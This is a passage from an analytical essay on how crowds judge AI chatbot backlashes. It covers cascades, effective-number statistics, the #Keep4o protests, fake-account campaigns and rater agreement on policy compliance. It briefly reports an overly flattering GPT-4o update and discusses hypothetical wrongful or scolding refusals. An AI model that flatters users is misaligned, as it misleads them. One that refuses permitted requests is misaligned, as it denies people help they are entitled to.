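The size of the crowd hardly changes these figures once a cascade has begun, because the people who join later add no information. Suppose a third of all backlashes grow past 5,000 posts for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a celebrity's repost. Then 10 of the 30 backlashes about breaches grow that large, and so do 15 of the other 45. The probability of a breach, given a very large backlash, is 10/25, which is still 40 percent.

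Real crowds aren't quite so mechanical. The laboratory cascades that Goeree and colleagues studied tended to correct themselves, so a backlash that keeps growing may be somewhat more likely to be right. If half of the backlashes about breaches grew past 5,000 posts, and still only a third of the others did, the probability that a very large one was about a breach would be 15/30, or 50 percent. That would be ten percentage points higher than for a backlash of 500 people.

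### Watching r/ChatGPT for a change

Developers and outsiders can also find warnings in users' posts without waiting for a backlash. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested this on the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, a paper accepted at the machine learning conference ICML. They studied 137,154 posts by 89,346 users from December 2022 to November 2025, after excluding very short posts and those with fewer than two comments, among others. They consider the forum's users a highly imperfect stand-in for all ChatGPT users.

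The researchers found that posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 percent of the total in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to it, or treating it as a companion, rose from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent in April 2025. Both trends turned upward when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But the method allowed trends to change only on the dates of twelve major releases, so it could not have placed the turn between releases, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the change.

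They then asked how early someone could have noticed. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, starts with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to describe each post using a few items from a fixed list of features. A language model then names the features, for example "login problems". The researchers trained the first version on the forum's first 16 weeks of posts, then ran later posts through it day by day, as if they were arriving live. Whenever the features described new posts noticeably less accurately than old ones, PuLSE built a new list from all the posts so far, which happened only three times.

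PuLSE also tests whether a chosen feature is becoming more common, by a method that resembles betting. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each day, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ · (x − m)

where x is the share of that day's posts with the feature, m is a benchmark 5 percent above the feature's past level, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, which the test adjusts as it goes. If the feature hasn't become more common than the benchmark, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. A stake above 10 therefore sets off an alert. The guarantee holds however often anyone looks, so a monitor can check every day without piling up false alerts.

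This kind of monitoring is slow. If the benchmark were 2 percent and the true share rose to 3 percent (invented figures), the stake could grow by only about 1 percent a day, and an alert would take at least 230 days. The method suits gradual changes, but a two-day backlash would be over long before the test raised an alert.

In the best case, Dai and colleagues got an alert about therapy posts on October 29, 2024. They say this was months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect, which needs some qualification. By their own account, OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o had a 300-word section on emotional reliance and mentioned language suggesting that some users were forming a connection with the model. They also cite a *Washington Post* article about AI therapy dated four days before the alert. OpenAI published a trial on users' emotional responses in March 2025, a month before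 public anger led it to withdraw an overly flattering GPT-4o update. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had been closely tracking this kind of use for about a year. If so, the alert would have been news mainly to outsiders, who had only anecdotes about how common the behavior was.

The researchers also benefited from hindsight, since they chose the therapy feature by hand after they knew what had happened. The first version of the feature list, from March 2023, captured therapy too poorly to ever produce an alert about it. A feature for gratitude toward ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, but they concede that nobody might have thought it important. Somebody monitoring in 2024 would have had to recognize which of several rising topics mattered.

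Still, the result is encouraging, partly because most of the posts were not complaints of the kind that start a backlash. A fifth of the posts about therapy alone told a personal story of ChatGPT's good effects, compared with 1.8 percent of all posts. A count of angry people would have missed them. The alert would have been a good reason to investigate, though it did not establish that anyone had come to harm, let alone that the model had breached OpenAI's policy.

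### Complaints about GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and initially withdrew GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts on the forum over the following week, of which 1,332 expressed frustration with a version of the product, objected to the removal of GPT-4o, or complained about lost conversations. Of those 1,332 posts, 406 (30.5 percent) involved emotional engagement. Dai and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's estimate that only about 2 percent of ChatGPT use is emotional, and regard the gap as some evidence of how much that use matters to people.

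Both numbers are accurate as reported, except that the researchers give OpenAI's figure as 1.9 percent in two places and as 1.8 percent beside the comparison itself. The figure comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and the Harvard economist David Deming. In his own account of the study, Deming puts the category, relationships and personal reflection, at 1.9 percent of all messages.

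The comparison is loose, because 30.5 percent is a share of complaints by Reddit users in one week, while 1.9 percent is a share of messages by all kinds of users. The 406 posts also include 242 that the researchers added by a broader criterion, for example because the author was grieving over lost conversations. Only 164, or 12.3 percent of the complaints, had the original labels for therapy or companionship. About 3.5 percent of the forum's posts over the three years had those labels, and the share was higher by 2025. Emotional users were therefore perhaps two or three times as common among the complainers as on the forum overall, rather than sixteen times.

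OpenAI's 1.9 percent figure probably understates companionship because its classifier put each message under a single topic. Someone who regards ChatGPT as a close friend and asks it what to cook would presumably count under recipes. Deming used the figure to rebut a *Harvard Business Review* article that had called therapy and companionship the top use of generative AI, based on Reddit and Quora posts. He was right that forum posts are a bad measure of how common a use is, but they may be a better measure of how strongly people feel about it.

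Many of these posters just wanted the old model back. An investigator would also have learned from them that many people had come to depend on it. That dependence may be a problem, even though few of them were complaining about it, and someone who only judged the crowd's complaint would have missed it.

### Harms that nobody screenshots

In the example of 1,000 disputed outputs, 70 of the 100 breaches caused no backlash. In total, 925 outputs caused none, so the absence of a backlash lowers the probability of a breach only from 10 percent to 7.6 percent. A developer who is reassured by the absence of a backlash makes much the same mistake as a crowd that treats a backlash as proof of a breach.

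The missed breaches are unlikely to be random. Cameron and Gordon discuss Prendergast's model of agencies that hand out services or benefits. In the model, clients complain when an agency refuses them something, whether or not the refusal was correct, but never when it grants them something they shouldn't have. Students likewise protest unexpectedly low grades from teaching assistants but not unexpectedly high ones.

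Chatbot users have the same incentives. The man who can't get an answer about his door lock posts a screenshot. If the chatbot had breached the policy by helping him get into his former wife's flat, he would have had no reason to tell anyone. Suppose that 50 of the 100 breaches are wrongful refusals and 50 are answers that the policy forbids, and that backlashes follow half of the refusals but only a tenth of the forbidden answers. There would be 30 backlashes, as before. A developer who looked for breaches only by investigating backlashes would find 25 wrongful refusals and 5 forbidden answers. If it then made the chatbot more willing to answer, the total number of breaches could rise.

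Some affected people may also be missing from the backlash. People who expect harassment online have good reason to stay out of public fights, so a chatbot that treats them badly may provoke a smaller backlash than one that annoys people who post freely.

The remedy is to keep some patrols, meaning random checks of quiet outputs. These checks find few breaches for the effort, about six in every 75 reviews in the example, but they are the only way to discover how many breaches the alarms miss. Without them, nobody could estimate the 30 percent.

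### Staged alarms and crying wolf

People can also raise false alarms on purpose. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, observe that anyone who reports to a legislator has an opportunity to lie, so the question is whether they have a motive. In their model, a legislator who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule can, under certain conditions, learn even from people who might be lying. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that those who raise alarms are by definition affected by the decision, and sums up what can make them credible: giving something up to report, suffering if they lie, or being known to want what the legislator wants.

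The person who posted the lock-picking screenshot may have none of these qualities. Posting takes little effort, an anonymous account has no reputation to lose, and the poster has a grievance. A locksmith who comments under his own name has more to lose by being wrong. Some chatbots let users publish a link to an entire conversation, which makes a complaint more credible than any number of reposts would, because readers no longer have to trust the poster. Cameron and Gordon similarly conclude that alarms raised by a politician's challenger can be very informative, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the politician can call them fake, and voters will often disregard them.

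Repeated false alarms can make it sensible to ignore all alarms. Cameron and Gordon describe research on American courts in which a dissenting judge alerts the Supreme Court to a bad decision. If the dissenter's views are too extreme and the alerts too frequent, the Supreme Court may start to ignore them. In the chatbot example, suppose that finding a breach is worth three times what an investigation costs. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a breach is above one third, as it is for a backlash at 40 percent. Now suppose that organized groups stir up backlashes about another 45 compliant outputs. The probability falls to 25 percent, so investigating is no longer worthwhile, and a developer who stops will miss the 30 real breaches too. Halving the cost of an investigation would help by lowering the threshold to one sixth.

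*A Theory of Strategic Oversight* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1995) shows in a formal model that the mere threat of an alarm can win an interest group concessions from an agency. A developer who fears another week of people angrily posting screenshots might likewise loosen a sensible rule in advance. Whether that counts as accountability or as giving in to pressure depends on whether the complaints would have been right.

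### Alarms without authority

McCubbins and Schwartz describe alarms that alert Congress, which can investigate an agency and punish it. Magazinnik says their argument assumes that agencies act as agents of Congress and that members of Congress want to be reelected, so members have both the power and the motive to respond. When an alarm concerns a chatbot, the company that would investigate is usually the one accused, and the crowd cannot force it to open its records. Companies want to keep their customers, but that motivates them to end the backlash, which they can do by apologizing for an output that complied with company policy or by waiting two days for the anger to fade.

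Defenders of the crowd might say that people should insist on a verdict because a company can ignore "please check" more easily than "you broke your own rules". This has some merit as a tactic, but it becomes less effective if such accusations turn out to be wrong 60 percent of the time. A demand to check is justified if there is a 40 percent chance that the company broke its rules, and it remains justified even if the company later proves that it did not.

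How the company responds can also be evidence. Suppose it publishes proof 80 percent of the time when an output complied with the policy. It would then rebut 36 of the 45 false alarms, leaving nine unrebutted along with the 30 real breaches. The probability of a breach after an unrebutted backlash would be 30/39, or 77 percent. But if the company publishes proof only 20 percent of the time, its silence raises the probability only from 40 to 45 percent. A low rate seems more realistic, because the proof often lies in a private conversation that the company shouldn't publish without the user's consent. The user is free to publish it, so if the person who posted the lock-picking screenshot keeps ignoring requests for the rest of the conversation, onlookers have some reason to suspect that the missing part would help the company.

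## How many separate judgments an AI backlash contains

Three thousand replies to the lock-picking screenshot are better evidence than 30 only if they contain more separate judgments. Statisticians express this as an effective number, which is how many independent judgments would be as informative as the correlated replies.

### The effective number

Suppose that n people each estimate a quantity, such as the weight of an ox, and that each estimate has the same variance, σ², a measure of how widely it tends to scatter. Let r be the average correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if one person's error gives no hint about another's and 1 if everyone always makes the same error. The average of n independent estimates has a variance of σ²/n. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is larger, because the part of the error that people share doesn't cancel:

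σ² · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100,000 judgments and r = 0.05, the formula gives 100,000 / 5,001, or about 20 separate judgments. A correlation of 0.05 between two people would be hard to notice. If each is right 60 percent of the time, both are right 36 percent of the time when their judgments are independent and 37.2 percent of the time with this correlation. But a crowd of 100,000 contains about five billion pairs, and the small correlations add up.

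| Average correlation | 10 judgments | 100 judgments | 1,000 judgments | 100,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

As the crowd grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and stops there.

The formula is exact for averaged estimates but only a guide for yes-or-no verdicts, because a majority's reliability also depends on how the correlation arises. In the opinion-leader model, where people copy the first poster at a rate c, the correlation between two followers is c². At 20 percent copying, a crowd of 1,001 has an effective number of about 24. If each judge has a competence of 0.6, a majority of 25 independent judges is right 85 percent of the time, but a majority of that crowd is right only 64 percent of the time. At 10 percent copying, the formula instead underestimates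 the majority's reliability.

The value of 0.05 is only an illustration, because to measure r for real backlashes, researchers would need many cases in which they knew the correct verdict. They can much more easily find out how many people are posting and what they are complaining about.

### Posts and accounts in #Keep4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. In *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected the public English posts with this hashtag from August 6 to 14, including replies. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts.

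Two researchers read every post separately, worked out themes together, and then marked each post for ten features, such as treating the chatbot as a companion or relying on it for work. They agreed on 95 percent of the markings, though much of that agreement could be chance because most features were rare. A standard measure that corrects for chance gave 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the measure Lai preferred for rare features gave 0.93. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Almost 59 percent had none of the ten features.

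More than half of the accounts posted once, but one posted 79 times, and the ten most active wrote 28 percent of all the posts. From Lai's figures for posts per account (a mean of 3.89 and a standard deviation of 8.00), two posts picked at random would come from the same account about 1.3 percent of the time. Suppose that each person expressed the same opinion in every post, and that different people's opinions were independent. The average correlation between posts would then be 0.013, and the effective number would be

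1,482 / (1 + 1,481 × 0.013) ≈ 73

Counting posts gives the ten busiest accounts more than a quarter of the votes. Counting each account once would raise the effective number of judgments to 381 if the accounts were independent. They probably weren't, since people using a hashtag can read each other's posts. With a correlation of only 0.05 between accounts, the effective number would be 19.

Lai acknowledges that 381 accounts may not represent the many users who experienced the change but didn't post. People also write for an audience, so they may have exaggerated their grief or anger. The sample covers one language, one platform and nine days, and Lai did not filter out automated accounts.

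Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the same hashtag in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and found 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, excluding replies and reposts. The protest was far larger than Lai's sample suggests, but the number of posts still overstates the number of protesters almost tenfold.

### A protest without a verdict

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Wu's daily counts peaked around the retirement. OpenAI went ahead, but it let business and education customers keep using GPT-4o in customized versions of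 ChatGPT until April 3, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

In the January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. This figure understates demand, because most users could not choose the model. If 5 percent of users were paying subscribers (an invented figure), then 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o were doing so. Even 0.1 percent would be 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, about 16 times the number of accounts that Wu counted. The protesters could therefore have been a small share of the people who still used GPT-4o, who were themselves a small share of ChatGPT's users. Posting also peaked when few people were still using the model, so the volume of posts was a poor guide to its popularity.

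Most of the protesters were expressing a preference rather than giving a verdict. Wu used a language model to classify the posts and found that 40 percent of those with a clear meaning gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, most often trust and a continuing relationship with the model, followed by its style of interaction. Wanting GPT-4o back is neither correct nor incorrect, so Condorcet's theorem does not apply to such a crowd, even if everyone in it is independent.

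Other protesters said that OpenAI had wronged them. Their complaints were about policy, since they concerned how OpenAI ought to treat its customers. Lai found that 52 percent of the 31 posts describing the change in words like "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Lai treats this as only suggestive because there were so few posts.

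Some of the complaints did make factual claims, such as that GPT-5 was a worse writer or less empathetic. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no published study had measured such claims, and research on AI companions supports interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. The grief interpretation seems too sweeping for the people whose work depended on GPT-4o, but it fits Lai's and Wu's counts fairly well.

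The effective number of separate judgments also understates how many people's wishes count. If 6,000 people miss a chatbot, 6,000 people have lost something they valued, even if they all copied the same slogan. OpenAI gave a reason of this kind for restoring GPT-4o, saying that some subscribers needed more time to adjust and preferred the model's warmth. That reason didn't require OpenAI to decide whether the crowd was right.

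### Who posts, and where

Even when people judge independently, their posts can mislead an observer if they choose for themselves whether to post. Suppose 10,000 people see the lock-picking screenshot, and 30 percent of them think the refusal was a breach. If 5 percent of that group post their opinion, but only 0.5 percent of the others do, there will be 150 posts calling it a breach and 35 saying it wasn't. So 81 percent of the posts will express a view that 30 percent of the readers hold. If a million people see the screenshot, there will be a hundred times as many posts, but the proportion will still be 81 percent. The effective-number formula doesn't account for this problem, because it measures how precise an average is, and this average reflects the opinions of people who post, not of everyone who saw the screenshot.

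Self-selection was even stronger in the #Keep4o data because the hashtag is a demand. Users who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use it.

People also choose where to post. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and used a language model to label which of the usable ones were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. In communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30.0 percent of the posts were toxic, compared with 4.4 percent in general AI communities. About two thirds of the toxic posts in general communities attacked AI systems and companies, while about two thirds of those in pro-AI communities attacked people who oppose AI. Much of the anger in a thread about the lock-picking screenshot might therefore be directed at other users.

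### The ordinary level of complaint

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, measured how much people complain about AI when there is no particular scandal. They collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums, dating from October 2022 to December 2025, and had a language model label the posts that mentioned a single AI system. Of the labeled posts, 38 percent were negative, 20 percent were positive and the rest were neutral. As a check, three people annotated 150 posts. The model labeled 51 of these negative and 34 positive, while the majority of the annotators labeled 42 negative and 26 positive. The model therefore probably exaggerates both shares, but complaints would still clearly outnumber praise.

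Complaints ordinarily outnumber compliments two to one on these forums, so a journalist who found that ratio the day after the lock-picking refusal would have been looking at a normal day. The normal level also changes. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27 percent in late 2022 to 46 percent in late 2025, so a share that would have been alarming in the first year was normal by the third.

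Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts from before and after a new model's release to see whether it changed people's opinions, using 46 days on each side for OpenAI. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5, the worst result for any OpenAI model they analyzed in detail. The later period had 9,106 posts, so about 940 more were negative than if the share had stayed the same. If about 40 percent of posts were negative before the release, which fits the long-term trend, roughly four in five of the negative posts after it reflected the usual level of complaint.

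Users complained more about declining performance, removed features, inconsistent behavior and a model that fell short of the hype. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 later that year, the negative share fell by 4.3 points and the positive share rose by 3.1. Complaints about removed features and unreliability dropped sharply, while some narrower technical complaints became more common. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery, in which anger calmed more than enthusiasm returned. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether GPT-5.1 won people over or their anger was fading anyway.

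They also warn that their significance tests treat posts as independent, although the same people post repeatedly and discussions come in bursts. We can use the effective number to check how much this matters. Their test statistic for the GPT-5 backlash was 178, and about 6 is enough for significance at the usual level, so the shift would remain significant even if it took 29 posts to equal one independent judgment. The statistic for the GPT-5.1 recovery was 25, so that result would lose significance if it took five. The evidence for the backlash is therefore stronger than the evidence for the recovery, although repeated posting alone probably doesn't create that much dependence on Reddit, where Dai and colleagues found about 1.5 posts per user on the main ChatGPT forum.

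Not every wave of complaints was about what a model said. DeepSeek's R1 brought the largest rise in negative posts, 16 points, of the eight releases that Rahimzadeh and colleagues analyzed in detail. Many of those posts came from people who kept getting errors when they tried to use R1 because demand had overwhelmed the service. After Claude 4.1, the negative share rose by 6.4 points, which Rahimzadeh and colleagues trace to a new weekly usage limit and a suspected loss of quality. Anthropic had acknowledged a performance bug that lasted several days, so the shared cause of many complaints can be a real fault.

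Anthropic's results weren't due to fans in forums devoted to Claude, either. In those forums, 36.7 percent of posts about Anthropic's models were negative, compared with 28.7 percent elsewhere. Rahimzadeh and colleagues caution that Reddit users are probably more technical than most users, and that some posts may be AI-written.

### Coordinated accounts

If one operator controls 200 accounts that repeat the same claim, the correlation between them is 1, and the formula gives an effective number of 200 / (1 + 199), which is 1. Now suppose 200 of the 3,000 accounts replying to the lock-picking screenshot belong to this operator, and the other 2,800 are independent. The average correlation across the thread is only about 0.0044, but the effective number falls to 210, because a simple count gives the operator 200 votes. Identifying and removing the operator's accounts raises the effective number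 to 2,800.

In the closest documented case, a set of X accounts began claiming in late 2025 that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI reported in *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) that the claims were entirely false. It concluded that the accounts were probably inauthentic and linked to a covert Chinese operation, partly because they promoted posts by that operation's accounts and because accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts, and no sign that genuine accounts with large followings had spread the claims.

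OpenAI was the target of the campaign, so it benefits from a finding that its critics were fake. But it did not report that the campaign had worked, which would have made the threat sound more serious. The campaign's claims were about data security, so the case shows that someone has tried to manufacture complaints against an AI company, but not that anyone has manufactured a backlash over a chatbot's answers.

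Fake accounts also took part in a larger dispute, over the data centers that AI companies are building in the United States. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) reports that operators probably in China posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons blaming data centers for high electricity prices. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that the debate "existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports no evidence that the campaign had a meaningful effect beyond its own accounts.

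In August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese network of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for the posts by searching for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had no engagement, and Linvill said that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers."

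Real opposition was widespread. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from that month in which 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area. A survey reaches people who would never have posted, so it avoids much of the self-selection in a backlash. Anyone who dismissed the opposition because X found 200 fake accounts would have been badly wrong about public opinion. Likewise, a company that finds bots among the replies to the lock-picking screenshot has a reason to remove them from the count, but it has learned nothing about whether the refusal was a breach.

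## What people conclude when they judge AI answers separately

A separate judgment is one made before seeing what anybody else concluded. If 3,000 people judged the lock-picking refusal this way, nobody could copy anybody else or post for likes, so their verdicts would depend only on the evidence and their own competence. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of separate judgments of AI answers, most of them about politics. In these studies, ordinary people were fairly perceptive, and opposing camps agreed more than an angry thread would suggest. Deciding whether an answer breaks a written rule was much harder.

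### A slant that both parties see

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 language models on 30 topics, such as the death penalty and school vouchers. Participants compared anonymous answers head to head, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Anonymity matters because someone who dislikes Elon Musk might find fault with anything by Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. The participants made 180,126 assessments, about 18 each.

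*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in seven of the eight. This is good evidence that participants were responding to something in the text, because Democrats judging only by their own loyalties would have found answers that lean their way neutral. Participants also rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, despite Musk's campaign against "woke" AI.

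In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run from the late summer of 2025, in which Democrats saw a left slant in three of five major models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that people had judged unslanted.

A perceived slant is not necessarily a fault. Hall argues that contested political questions have "no ground truth" against which to measure bias, and he told Harrison that a factually correct answer may not always seem neutral. He and his colleagues don't think correct answers that seemed biased explain their results, because they chose topics on which people disagree mainly about values. But a backlash can easily start over a factual answer. For example, if a chatbot correctly reports which government ran the larger deficit, half its readers might think it is biased.

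An answer's slant can also depend on instructions that a screenshot doesn't show. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a test in which 80 percent of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 43 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat what appears to be the same test, which the *Washington Post* ran. The results were similar under the newspaper's conditions, but the share of ChatGPT's answers that were purely left-leaning fell to 62 percent without the newspaper's 30-word limit and to 34 percent without any of its standing instructions. If a user had told a chatbot weeks earlier to keep its answers to one sentence, thousands of people could rightly call a screenshotted answer one-sided without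 knowing that the user's instruction had caused it.

### Answers that both sides approve of

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked whether opposing camps can approve of the same answer. They took 200 prompts on 20 divisive American issues from Reddit posts and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote two one-sided answers, one for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side.

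The 7,434 participants each stated their own position on four of the issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it or how the researchers had prompted it. They then rated how far they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", giving 208,152 ratings in total.

On every issue, at least one type of answer had an average approval score above 0.60 on both sides. The scale runs from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", so 0.60 is mild approval, less than halfway from neutral (0.5) to "agree" (0.75), and not the share of people who approved. Answers on hate speech and school vouchers scored highest, at 0.70 on both sides.

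Averaged over all the issues, approval of the balanced answers was 0.68 on the more conservative side and 0.69 on the more liberal side. That was only a little lower than the roughly 0.75 people gave to answers that argued for their own side, and well above the less than 0.50 they gave to answers that argued against it. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people objecting to any mention of the other side's view. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

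Default answers from every model except Grok were more popular with liberals on average, which broadly fits what Westwood and his colleagues found. Grok's default answers were not more popular with either side overall, though people had earlier rated its answers among the most left-leaning. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies tested different versions of Grok, and people can approve of an answer and still see a slant in it.

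The ratings also show how a well-liked answer could cause a backlash. For balanced answers, 42 percent of participants gave an average of 0.75 or more across the seven statements, and only 4 percent gave 0.25 or less. If a million people saw such an answer and reacted as the participants did, 40,000 would strongly dislike it. If one in ten of them posted about it, there would be 4,000 condemnations, even though about ten times as many people liked the answer as disliked it.

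### Charged prompts and viral screenshots

Answers to politically or emotionally charged prompts got significantly lower approval than answers to neutral prompts on the same issues. Models may answer charged questions worse, or people who have just read an angry question may judge the reply more harshly. The study can't separate these explanations, because the models wrote a different answer to each prompt.

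Either would matter for viral screenshots, which probably contain more charged prompts than ordinary conversations do. A user who asks how to pick a lock and gets an answer has nothing to post, but someone who writes "go on, lecture me like the coward you are" and gets a lecture has a screenshot that people will share. If so, the exchanges that spread tend to be those people approve of least, and a public that knows a chatbot from its screenshots will think worse of it than its users do. Stray and colleagues' participants also saw the whole prompt, whereas a person who posts a screenshot can crop out the provocation.

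Even careful, balanced wording may not keep an AI answer from seeming biased. Stray and colleagues cite research on the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Some experiments suggest that the same text can look hostile as a news report but neutral or favorable when readers don't think of it as mass media. A chatbot's private reply becomes something like mass media once thousands of people share it, so it may well look more biased in a screenshot than it did in the chat. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI answers.

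### Approval, slant and breach

None of these participants judged whether an answer broke a developer's policy. A slanted answer can comply with the policy, for example if the user asked for the case for one side. Users can also like answers that violate it, as OpenAI learned when its users' ratings favored an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

Another finding by Stray and colleagues suggests why people confuse the two. Participants rated whether they approved of an answer and whether it was fair, summarized the issue well, included their view, or was biased against them. These are different questions, but the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers treat them as measures of a single underlying attitude. Earlier studies of how people judge the news had found the same. If answers to "Did this answer break the rules?" also reflect that attitude, people who dislike the lock-picking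 refusal will tend to say, sincerely, that it broke the rules.

People's preferences may be a decent guide to what an AI company's policy favors. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts without reading the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. This is probably the best evidence that a crowd can judge competently without knowing the rules.

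But there are reasons to discount this result. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may reflect what people like, regardless of the Spec. OpenAI also calls the Spec "inherently underspecified" and says that ranking answers by it objectively isn't feasible. People's rankings differed from the model's mostly on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories, which seem likely subjects for a backlash. Choosing the best of four answers is also easier than deciding whether one answer was unacceptable. And where people's rankings conflicted with the Spec, OpenAI considered changing the Spec, so it was treating the rankings as opinions about the policy, not as judgments that an answer had violated it.

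### Raters who had the policy text

If the problem is that people in a crowd haven't read the rules, giving them the rules should help. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) hired three people who specialize in labeling data for AI developers and showed them 60 answers with statements from OpenAI's Model Spec. The three judged whether each answer complied, going only by the statement.

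The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If two raters agree on a share a of the cases, and would agree on a share c by luck, then

kappa = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than luck gives 0. The three pairs of raters had kappas of 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low figures to most of the answers being compliant. If two raters each call 90 percent of answers compliant, they will agree 82 percent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so they could agree that often and still have a kappa of zero. But this explanation doesn't help anyone looking for breaches. Each of these raters would call six of the 60 answers breaches, and by chance they would pick the same answer less than once on average. When kappa is near zero, one rater's accusation is almost no guide to whether another,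 reading the same rule, would make it too. With only 60 answers, though, one or two shared accusations would have raised the figures considerably.

Some rules are also hard to apply because their wording conflicts with their purpose. Under the Spec, models had to help prevent imminent harm, but also give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. When a user asked how to resuscitate a friend who had stopped responding after swallowing water, three leading models gave detailed CPR instructions. All three AI judges marked all three answers as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the answers were right and blame the wording of the rule. Most people would also think the answers were right, so a crowd that relied on common sense would have reached a different verdict from a careful reader of the text.

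Other rules are much easier to judge. The Spec asked for refusals of about one sentence with no preaching, and the judges could easily tell which answers did that. A long, scolding refusal of the lock-picking question would have broken this rule even if the chatbot had been right to refuse. Someone annoyed by the tone might then have been right that the chatbot broke a rule, though not in the way the caption claimed.

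*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports similar trouble with customer-service agents that had to follow a company's written policy. Human annotators agreed on 65 to 74 percent of cases, and their labels converged only when the researchers narrowed the question to the outcome. None of the automated evaluators beat a rule that declared every case compliant, and the strongest AI judge did worse when it was given the policy document. The paper suggests that judging compliance combines interpreting a document, working out what the agent should have done and assessing how things turned out. It proposes breaking a policy into clauses that someone can check against individual events, and marking the clauses that are open to interpretation.

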